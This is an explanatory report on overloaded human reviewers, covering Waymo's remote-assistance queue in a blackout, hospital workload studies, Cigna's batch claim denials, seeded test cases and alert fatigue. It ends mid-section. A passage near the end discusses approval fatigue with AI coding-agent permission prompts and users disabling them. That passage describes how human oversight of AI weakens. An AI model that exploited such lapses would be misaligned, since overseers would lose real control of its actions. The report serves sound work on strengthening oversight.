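- Firefighters were dispatched to a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. A dispatcher was on hold by 5:45 and still on hold at 5:53.

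At 5:46 p.m., during the last of these delays, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on several points:

| | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | Requests surged at about 5 p.m. | A car blocked firefighters at 2:20 p.m., and hotline calls began at about 3 p.m. |
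| After the suspension at 5:55 p.m. | Staff worked faster to park or recall the cars | Most incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. |
| Cars moved by first responders | Two known instances | At least four incidents |
| Effect on emergency services | The company would not speculate | Three documented fire department incidents |

Waymo and the city may differ about the start partly because they counted different things. Waymo described the volume of requests across its fleet, while the city recorded individual cars in the way, which could have stopped for other reasons. The city also warns that its records were not designed to measure the effects of driverless cars and that its figures are probably too low, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. It is hard to say how much of the disruption came from the cars and how much from the power cut.

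The timing of the incident reports fits the recovery calculation. Ending the taxi service stopped new trips, but cars were still on the street and requests were still in the queue. Newsday quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began to have trouble. In the running example, ending the surge an hour earlier would shorten the recovery by two hours.

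Delays probably also created more requests. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote agent might have had to free one before another could move. Erlang C does not model this feedback because it assumes that queue length does not affect the arrival rate.

Officials at a city hearing on March 2, 2026 said there were at least 63 manual retrievals, SFCTA reports. That is consistent with the company's percentage, since 4% of 1,593 is about 64. Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had delayed its remote assistance and its hotline. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," a company representative said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has since changed its system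 so that cars don't need to ask about dark signals in a regional outage.

### Why a staffing ratio says little

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). These figures are from two months after the blackout and may not match the staffing that day.

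Whether 70 agents are enough depends on two numbers that the ratio leaves out:

utilisation = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request / agents

With 43 vehicles per agent, a service could be comfortable or overloaded, depending on how often vehicles send requests and how long each request takes to answer. If each of the 3,000 vehicles sent one request an hour and each took 30 seconds, the work would occupy 25 of the roughly 70 agents, a utilisation of 36%. If each vehicle sent two requests an hour and each took a minute, the work would need 100 agents, and utilisation would be 143%.

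Even the average request rate and handling time are not enough to predict delays, because requests may coincide. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send a 30-second request within the same minute and no others arrive that hour. The 70 agents are busy for only 12% of the hour, but they can answer just 280 requests in the first two minutes, so roughly 700 vehicles stand still for longer than that. Clearing all the requests takes about seven minutes if every agent is free at the start and can handle that kind of request.

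Some remote agents may not be able to handle every type of request. Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff in February 2026, and Waymo replied that it matches each request with an agent certified for that type. The most complex work goes only to a specialist team in the United States, which is included in the 70 agents. When requests of one type surge, the team available to handle them can therefore be much smaller than 70.

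*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. The driverless-truck company Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo treated its request frequency and its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, even though it had published the total numbers of operators and vehicles. SFCTA notes that Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors the ratio or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

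Waymo told the senator in a letter that the raw number of requests would be misleading, because the car resolves the vast majority itself before an agent answers. This is a reasonable objection to measuring workload by the raw count, since a request that the car withdraws leaves the queue unanswered, as when a caller hangs up. The number of requests that agents answer would avoid this problem, but Waymo didn't provide that either. Withdrawals may also relieve the queue least when relief matters most, since some cars in the blackout stayed at dark junctions until an agent replied.

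The published figures set an upper limit on how often agents can answer requests, though the limit depends on the assumed handling time. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's vehicles together drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour, so agents could answer at most about one request for every three miles driven. The true rate could be a small fraction of that.

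The inquiry obtained figures for latency, but the public can learn little about queues from them, because latency is only the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and said these figures exclude the time needed to assign a request and answer it. For the complete process it gave only an average, "a matter of seconds", and no worst case. An average over millions of miles could stay at a few seconds even if one evening's requests had waited many minutes. Markey has since asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote assistance, as reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

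Waymo says it plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day, together with projected trips and mileage. Call centres forecast demand in much the same way. The method suits a normal Saturday but gives little warning of an event that makes many cars send help requests at once. In November 2026 a storm left several Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company paused service there again. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, attributes the resulting traffic jams to the flooding and not to slow answers from remote staff, but many cars had again met the same obstacle together.

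## How heavy load leads to rubber-stamping, and how to detect it

The formulas in the previous section assume that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case, however long the queue is. Reviewers tend to speed up when work piles up and slow down after a long stretch of it, so the formulas can be wrong in either direction. Hurried reviewers may also start rubber-stamping, which waiting times don't show. Rubber-stamping means approving or closing cases without an examination that could have changed the outcome.

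### Working speed under load

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured both changes of pace at a large American teaching hospital. They compared moving patients around the building with caring for patients on the heart and chest surgery unit. Load was the share of transporters who were busy or the share of the unit's beds that were full. Overwork was how far load had exceeded its usual level over the previous four hours for transporters, or over the previous week for the surgery unit.

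| | Patient transport | Heart and chest surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 17,000 trips | 2,740 patients |
| Average time | 13 minutes | 13 days |
| Effect of higher load | 20% more load: 3% faster | 10% more load: stays about 20% shorter |
| Effect of overwork | Load ten points above usual: 0.9% slower | Load one point above usual: stays 2% longer |

Stays on the surgery unit could have become shorter just because staff discharged patients early. Patient transport is a useful check because transporters can't save time by leaving a trip unfinished. They did speed up, but only slightly.

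The hospital kept no record of transport errors, such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so the study couldn't test whether faster trips had more errors. For surgery, it could measure deaths. When load had been ten points above usual for the week before a patient's admission, the risk of dying in hospital was about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8%, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Load during the stay had no significant link with deaths in hospital. It did lead to earlier discharge, which was associated with slightly more deaths in the following 30 days, but Kc and Terwiesch estimated the increase at less than one in 1,000 cases. If reviewers resemble hospital staff, managers should be more concerned about a long period of overwork than about one busy afternoon.

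Speeding up also has a limit. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of two years of data from 203 California hospitals, found that patients' stays first got longer as hospitals filled. Past a tipping point, staff discharged patients early to relieve congestion, and stays got shorter. But above 93% occupancy, stays got longer again, apparently because the remaining patients needed more work. A review team could reach a similar limit if it closed the easy cases first and left the hard ones for later. Its average time per case would then rise while the manager was expecting faster reviews.

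*Doctors Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) analysed more than 100,000 visits to one hospital's emergency department. On the evening shift, average treatment time rose from 3.2 to 3.9 hours as the waiting room filled, then fell to 3.3 hours when it was fullest. Under heavy load, doctors took 26% longer to place their first order and nurses took 11% longer to deliver medicines, probably because they were dividing their attention among more patients. Staff made up some of the time by ordering tests while patients were still waiting for a room and sometimes, mainly in the fast-track area for minor cases, by doing less for each patient.

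Requesting missing documents before a reviewer opens the case saves time by giving the reviewer the same evidence sooner, whereas skipping a check saves time by making the review less thorough. Batt and Terwiesch found that models with fixed service times overestimate congestion. A manager who relies on such a model may expect a backlog and be reassured when none appears, even if reviewers are skipping checks.

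### Keeping up by looking less

In the earlier surge to 48 cases an hour, the backlog grew because the six reviewers still spent ten minutes on each case. If they cut that to 7.5 minutes, they would finish 48 an hour, and the backlog would stop growing apart from random variation. At 6.25 minutes, the mean wait would be 3.7 minutes, down from 5.9 minutes in normal conditions. Someone who watched only the queue would conclude that the team was coping well and perhaps had people to spare.

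Utilisation is still 133%, because capacity is measured in proper examinations, which still take ten minutes each. A dashboard that estimated capacity from recent output would show 100% or less.

An average of about 7.5 minutes can also come from two different ways of working. Reviewers might spend a quarter less time on every case, or they might examine 35 cases for the full ten minutes and close the other 13 after 30 seconds each. If a third of the provisional decisions are wrong, as in a normal hour, the second pattern lets through about four wrong decisions an hour that reviewers have barely examined.

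*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output where errors are costly, separates the errors that reviewers catch from those they miss. If V outputs need review, a share p of them are wrong, and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, then reviewers catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d).

Suppose reviewers in the running example detect 90% of errors in a normal hour but only 70% when they rush, and a third of the provisional decisions are wrong in both cases. In a normal hour, they find nine errors and miss one. In the surge, they find about 11 and miss about five. Only the errors they find appear in the records, so the recorded number rises in the surge even though they miss more.

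The closest field evidence on time and review quality in this literature comes from patent offices. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. According to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, they then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Like reviewers of abstained cases, examiners decide one file after another. Hurried reviewers may similarly become more likely to approve whatever the system proposed.

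### Claim denials at Cigna

Rubber-stamping can also be part of a system's design, with no surge in cases. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is roughly 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes a case.

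Cigna's PXDX process compared the procedure on each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. When the two didn't match, the system marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed off on the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. The doctors were confirming denials the system had proposed, rather than deciding claims on which it had abstained.

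Cost seems to have been the reason. Reviewing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. The monthly scorecards showed how many PXDX cases each doctor had cleared, so a very fast reviewer would have looked productive.

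Complaints were not a reliable check either. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and a low appeal rate can't establish that the denials were right. One patient, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. This single reversal can't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

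Cigna disputes much of this account. It told the reporters that PXDX speeds up payment for routine claims, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a proposed class action in California, the company calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies, in its answer to the complaint, that PXDX is an "algorithm". If a claim depends only on whether two codes match, a brief look may be enough to confirm a mismatch. But it could hardly uncover a medical reason to pay anyway, which is what the patients' lawyers say a doctor's review is for.

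The judge let part of the lawsuit go ahead at the end of March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He dismissed the claim for denied benefits but allowed some of the plaintiffs to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. No court had yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

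Reviewers who did open files also had short time targets. A 2024 ProPublica article (reposted by the physicians' group PNHP) describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 with a "handle time" of four minutes for approving expensive treatment in advance. A former medical director recalled colleagues saying they couldn't do the cases well in that time. Cigna told the reporters that the dashboard was inaccurate. The article also cites court testimony in a case involving Aetna, another insurer, that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, which is one every 12 minutes over 2,000 working hours.

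### Experiments on time pressure

In a controlled experiment, researchers can separate the effect of a time limit from the difficulty of the case. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants did this alone and then, after a gap of two weeks, with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round they had a ten-second countdown. Their average errors, in percentage points, were:

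| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The countdown's effect was not statistically significant across both rounds, but was barely significant in the round without AI. People with a ten-second countdown and an AI estimate did better on average than people with neither, even though about half of the AI estimates contained substantial errors.

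The countdown raised people's average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). A wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon an answer on the right side of a clinical cut-off in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 28 points compared with 19 points, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be confident about the difference. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a clock on the screen. A ten-second limit can't reproduce the effect of working through a long queue for hours.

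Other studies conflict on the effect of extra time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medical services, cites research in which people who had enough time after seeing AI advice followed it less blindly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decisions in emergency medicine, cites research in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's. Both findings could be true if extra time helps people tell good advice from bad. They should then accept more of the good and less of the bad, so their overall acceptance rate could rise or fall.

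*Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis, looked at right and wrong advice separately. When the stakes were low, people who took longer had about three times the odds of sticking to a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They were also less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. Participants facing higher stakes took longer, but their decision time was not linked to resisting wrong advice. Participants chose how long to take, so the slower answers may have come from more careful people or harder cases.

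Time pressure doesn't always lower quality. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also cites an experiment in which people under pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds. Seeing the recommendation first may not help with abstained cases, where it is much more likely to be wrong. Still, a fall from ten minutes to 7.5 is not proof of rubber-stamping, because the ten minutes may have included slack, or the reviewers may have learned to recognise a new type of case. To find out, the organisation has to measure decision quality.

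### Four ways to measure review quality

Many organisations depend on reviewers whose accuracy they may never have measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become overloaded without anyone noticing, well before any particular failure gets through. They recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and tracking measures such as queue age, time per case, overrides and detection of planted errors.

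Time per case is the easiest measure to collect and the first to change when reviewers start rubber-stamping. The average can hide the problem, as the example with 35 full examinations and 13 half-minute ones shows. The share of cases closed in under a minute would have exposed that pattern within an hour or two. Plotting the time spent on each case against the number of cases waiting also helps, because a reviewer who speeds up whenever the queue grows is probably reacting to the queue rather than the cases.

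But a case can sit open on a screen while the reviewer does something else, and reviewers who know their time is being measured can wait before they click. Reviewers who are working hard may also run the wrong checks. In a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error. They had spent their time on generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed a fault, so a time log would not have revealed the problem.

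The agreement rate, the share of provisional decisions that reviewers approve, is also easy to collect. A rate near 100% is alarming if the system is supposed to defer only doubtful cases, but it may also mean that the system was right. The earlier surge to 76 cases an hour shows how badly the rate can mislead. In this table, reviewers are right 90% of the time on the cases they examine and approve the others unread:

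| | Normal hour (33% of provisional decisions wrong) | Surge, extra cases all decided correctly (13% wrong) | Surge, half of the extra cases decided wrongly (43% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every case | 63% | 79% | 55% |
| Examine half, approve half unread | 82% | 90% | 78% |

An agreement rate of 78% or 79% during the surge could mean that reviewers examined every case or that they skipped half of them. If they skipped half, about 16 wrong decisions an hour go through unread. The agreement rate therefore needs a baseline, such as the rate on similar cases when the queue was short.

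An independent second review gives a better comparison. Another person reviews a sample of finished cases, with enough time and without seeing the first decision, and the organisation counts how often the two decisions differ. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar method for past cases. They suggest establishing the right answer without time pressure, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

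The reversal rate differs from the error rate because second reviewers make mistakes too. If both reviewers are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases. If the first reviewer's accuracy falls to 70%, they disagree on 34%. But errors are often not independent. Two people with the same training may miss the same thing, and a colleague may uphold a decision that an outsider rejects, as happened in the Cigna appeal. Appealed cases are also a poor substitute for a random sample, since many people never appeal.

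The fourth measure is the seeded test case, a case with a known correct answer placed in the review queue without the reviewers' knowledge. Reid and colleagues suggest using synthetic failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. Seeded cases measure reviewers' accuracy directly, provided that reviewers can't recognise them and the system's provisional decision is wrong in enough of them. If the system's decision were right in every seeded case, a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score.

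Seeded cases are less informative during a distribution shift because they come from cases the organisation already understands, while new cases in the queue may be of a kind nobody has labelled yet. Reviewers may score 90% on last year's blurred scans and do much worse on images from the new scanner. Cases with clear answers are also easier than the borderline ones a system tends to defer, so the score will probably overstate reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases. The organisation must also remove each seeded case before the decision takes effect, or it may send a letter to a fictional applicant.

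### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether its reviewers' accuracy has fallen from 90% in a normal period to 70% in a surge. A standard formula for the number of seeded cases it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. With 0.9 and 0.7, n is 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 59.

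The reviewers in the running example handle 300 cases in a ten-hour day. If 2% of those are seeded, they see six seeded cases a day, so collecting the 59 needed to detect the larger fall takes ten days. The five-hour surge in the previous section would be over long before then, and its 240 reviews would have included only about five seeded cases. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 80%, takes about 196 seeded cases in each period, or nearly 33 days. Measuring a single person is also slower, because each of the six reviewers sees about one seeded case a day and would need 59 working days to show the larger fall.

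If a long record from normal periods already shows that reviewers score 90%, the organisation needs only about 25 seeded cases from the surge, or roughly four days' worth, to detect a decline. Complete rubber-stamping shows up sooner. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of wrong provisional decisions would miss three seeded ones in a row only once in 1,000 times, so three straight misses are a strong warning. A partial decline, in which reviewers still read the cases but miss more errors, takes weeks to establish.

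Raising the seeding rate gives faster results but uses up reviewer capacity. At 30 real cases an hour, adding 2% more cases as seeds lengthens the mean wait from 5.9 to about 7 minutes. Adding 10% would produce 59 seeded cases in two days, but the mean wait would rise to about 16 minutes. During a surge, every seeded case also takes ten minutes of review time that would otherwise go to a real one.

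Second review after the surge avoids that problem. Because second reviewers also make mistakes, distinguishing 18% disagreement from 34% takes about 114 cases from the surge and 114 from a normal period. At ten minutes each, that is 38 hours of work, which the organisation can do once the queue is short. The surge sample consists of cases that reviewers handled under pressure, and the organisation may still be able to correct some of the wrong decisions. The result comes too late to protect the people affected during the surge, when a manager has to rely on time per case, which gives faster but less certain evidence.

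### Remedies and their cost in capacity

Most ways to protect the quality of review either need more reviewer time or make the shortage of it visible. In the running example, they would have these effects:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Keep every case at ten minutes when 48 arrive an hour | The backlog grows by 12 an hour |
| Add reviewers at 48 an hour | Eight only match the arrivals; ten bring utilisation down to 80% |
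| Give each reviewer a ten-minute break every hour | Capacity falls from 36 to 30 an hour, which leaves no slack on a normal day |
| Send 10% of cases for second review by the same team | At 30 an hour, the mean wait rises from 5.9 to about 16 minutes |
| Prepare files so that a proper examination takes nine minutes | Capacity rises from 36 to 40 an hour, and the normal mean wait falls to 2.5 minutes |

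Although a minimum time per case doesn't make anyone read more carefully, it stops reviewers from rushing to keep up with a surge unnoticed. The backlog grows instead, and the manager can see that something has to change. Reid and colleagues propose that when load exceeds the agreed limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers. They add that reviewers need the authority to stop or reverse an action, since somebody who can only approve has little reason to examine a case closely.

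Extra staff help only if they can arrive in time and know the work. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* estimates that using flexible labour at times of high occupancy, rather than relying on staff to speed up, could have saved its hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months. A review team could train people from other departments and call on them when the queue reaches a set length. Breaks are harder to justify from the table, but Kc and Terwiesch found that overworked staff slow down anyway, so some of the capacity gained by skipping breaks may be temporary.

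Preparing the files is the only remedy in the table that shortens a review without removing any part of it. Emergency staff did much the same when they ordered tests before a room was free. For reviewers of AI agents, which leave long logs of their actions, Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group and summarise the logs. A summary can leave out an important detail, so the organisation should run seeded cases through the new process before counting the saved minute as extra capacity.

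An organisation can also reduce its review load through its choice of system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and the other 39.2%. At 600 cases an hour, the second system would need about 58 more reviews an hour, enough to occupy nearly ten more reviewers at ten minutes a case.

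## Alert fatigue: why people stop responding

Reviewers can stop examining cases properly even when they have enough time for each one. Most research on this problem comes from hospitals, where software sends doctors and nurses warnings and reminders. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond appropriately less often because they receive too many alerts, or too many that do not matter. Ignoring a useless alert is an appropriate response, so a clinician who dismisses most alerts is not necessarily fatigued.

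### Overload, desensitisation and discounting

Overload occurs when so many signals arrive together that people can't sort the useful ones from the rest. With desensitisation, people gradually react less to a signal they have seen many times, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Discounting is a reasonable response to signals that are usually wrong. Someone who has checked twenty alerts and found nothing will expect little from the next one.

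Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, treat overload and desensitisation as separate models of alert fatigue. They also mention probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as acting on it has paid off, which is close to discounting. The distinction matters in practice because each explanation suggests a different remedy:

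| Explanation | Responses fall when | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More signals arrive together, or each is harder to interpret | Send fewer at a time and make them clearer |
| Desensitisation | The same signal has been in use for longer | Retire old signals or change how they look |
| Discounting | A smaller share of signals matters | Remove those that are usually wrong |

More than one explanation can apply at once. A false alarm that recurs every day adds to people's workload, becomes familiar, and gives them reason to expect the next one to be false too.

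### Evidence from 1.6 million alerts

Ancker and colleagues tested the first two explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

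Clinicians who received more reminders per patient visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30% lower for each additional reminder. The rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug warnings.

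The 30% is a proportional fall, for example from an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6 per visit, while one who gets four and accepts 14% acts on 0.56. If the extra reminder causes the lower rate, adding it slightly reduces the number of reminders the clinician acts on.

Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were about as likely to accept reminders as the others. But yearly totals are a poor measure of how rushed someone was on a particular afternoon, since a part-time clinician can have a low total and very full days. The result therefore doesn't contradict the hospital studies in which staff changed their pace under heavy load.

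Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. Desensitisation should have made acceptance start high and then fall. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

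Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians were also already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have stopped reacting to alerts in general before the new ones appeared. An earlier study that the paper cites did find that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

The main weakness of the New York study is that it compared clinicians with one another and did not test whether acceptance rose when reminders were taken away from some of them. Clinicians with many reminders may have had more complicated patients, and the researchers could adjust for this only roughly. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit unexpectedly accepted more reminders, which suggests that the adjustment was incomplete.

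Ignoring reminders may cause repeats as well as result from them, because a clinician who dismisses a reminder without doing the task is likely to see it again. Since no one reviewed the 1.6 million alerts by hand, the study can't show how many dismissals were mistakes.

Firmer evidence for overload comes from a different setting, a randomised trial of public health messages also cited by Ancker and colleagues. Each additional message per week cut the odds that people remembered a message's content by 41%. But an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed. The number of alerts probably matters less than how many arrive together and how many are worth reading.

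### What doctors say about it

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors seldom complained about the number of alerts unless the alerts were repetitive, irrelevant or simultaneous. One described getting up to ten in a single encounter and struggling to tell which deserved attention.

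Some doctors no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading the rest, which one doctor compared to playing "whack-a-mole". Doctors often didn't find these quick dismissals tiring. They were tired by alerts that took effort to interpret, and some eventually began dismissing those quickly too. Dismissing alerts may therefore protect people from exhaustion, so asking reviewers whether they feel tired could miss the ones who have stopped reading the alerts.

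The interviews also contain evidence of desensitisation. Some doctors became more careful after making a mistake, but went back to clicking automatically once nothing had gone wrong for a while. Interviews with twenty volunteers can't show how common this is, and Newton and colleagues did not compare the volunteers' accounts with system records.

New doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching their colleagues do it, and alerts sent to a whole team got less attention because everyone could assume somebody else would respond. A shared review queue could have the same problem if no case has a named owner.

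### Why a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue

Overriding an alert means dismissing it or going ahead despite it. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of warnings that two drugs may interact badly. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

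The share of inappropriate overrides varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%. If these are shares of the overridden warnings, then at the same average override rate, 1,000 warnings could include about 26 inappropriate overrides or more than 700. Clinicians are mostly filtering out useless warnings in the first case, but ignoring warnings they should act on in the second.

Equally fatigued people can also accept warnings at different rates. In the New York data, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and physicians 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on the warnings because they have less training in pharmacology.

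Researchers often treat the override rate as a measure of fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one stated a rule for deciding whether fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

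Misjudging why people override alerts can lead to a harmful fix. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which drug-interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. General fatigue should affect all types of alert about equally, so clinicians may have been underestimating the risk of drug interactions. If so, showing fewer of these warnings could cause clinicians to miss dangerous interactions, while explaining the severity more clearly might help.

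Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Researchers have yet to validate this measure. A review team could apply it by tracking the share of wrong provisional decisions that reviewers correct. If that share fell from 90% to 75% over several months while the cases and queues stayed similar, fatigue would be a plausible explanation.

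Permission prompts from AI coding agents raise the same difficulty. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of prompts and says this suggests that manual review can become habitual. But careful reviewers would also approve most prompts if few were dangerous. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests and someone who reads nothing approves 100%, a difference that would be very hard to notice in usage records.

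A better measure than the approval rate is the share of dangerous requests that people stop, and whether that share falls during a session. Anthropic also compared manual review with its automatic mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, and reports that automatic mode did as well or better on every measure it tested. This comparison is a stronger argument against relying on prompts than the approval rate.

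Tired users may also turn off the safeguard. An earlier post by Anthropic describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. It notes that a setting lets users disable all the prompts, but that this is unsafe in most situations.

### When most signals are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. The Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts surged in 2020, now has a second version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. It outperformed the old version on every measure. Given one encounter with sepsis and one without, it scored the one with sepsis higher 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system.

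At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 1.8% of the encounters in the analysis led to sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of these, the model left 96% of the other encounters unflagged. At these rates, 10,000 encounters would include 180 with sepsis, and the model would flag 108 of them. It would also flag about 393 of the 9,820 without sepsis, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Across the four systems, the share of flags that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%.

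The burden is heavier if staff respond to every high score, because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. In that case, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. They did not measure how staff responded, but most of the alerts would be false, so staff would have reason to expect little from them.

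Deferred cases usually need correction more often than that. In the running example, a third of the provisional decisions sent to reviewers are wrong. Suppose instead that the system's confidence score is worse at finding errors, so that only 6 of the 30 cases deferred each hour (20%) need correction. The earlier surge then adds 46 unfamiliar but harmless cases an hour, so 6 of 76 (about 8%) need correction.

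At ten minutes a case, a reviewer who used to encounter a wrong decision every 50 minutes on average now encounters one about every two hours. The chance that 20 cases in a row are correct has risen from about 1% to 19%. Reviewers have good reason to think each case is less likely to be wrong, but there are still six wrong decisions an hour, and they do as much harm as before. Reviewers could safely give cases less attention only if they could recognise the harmless ones before examining them.

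### Why people miss rare errors

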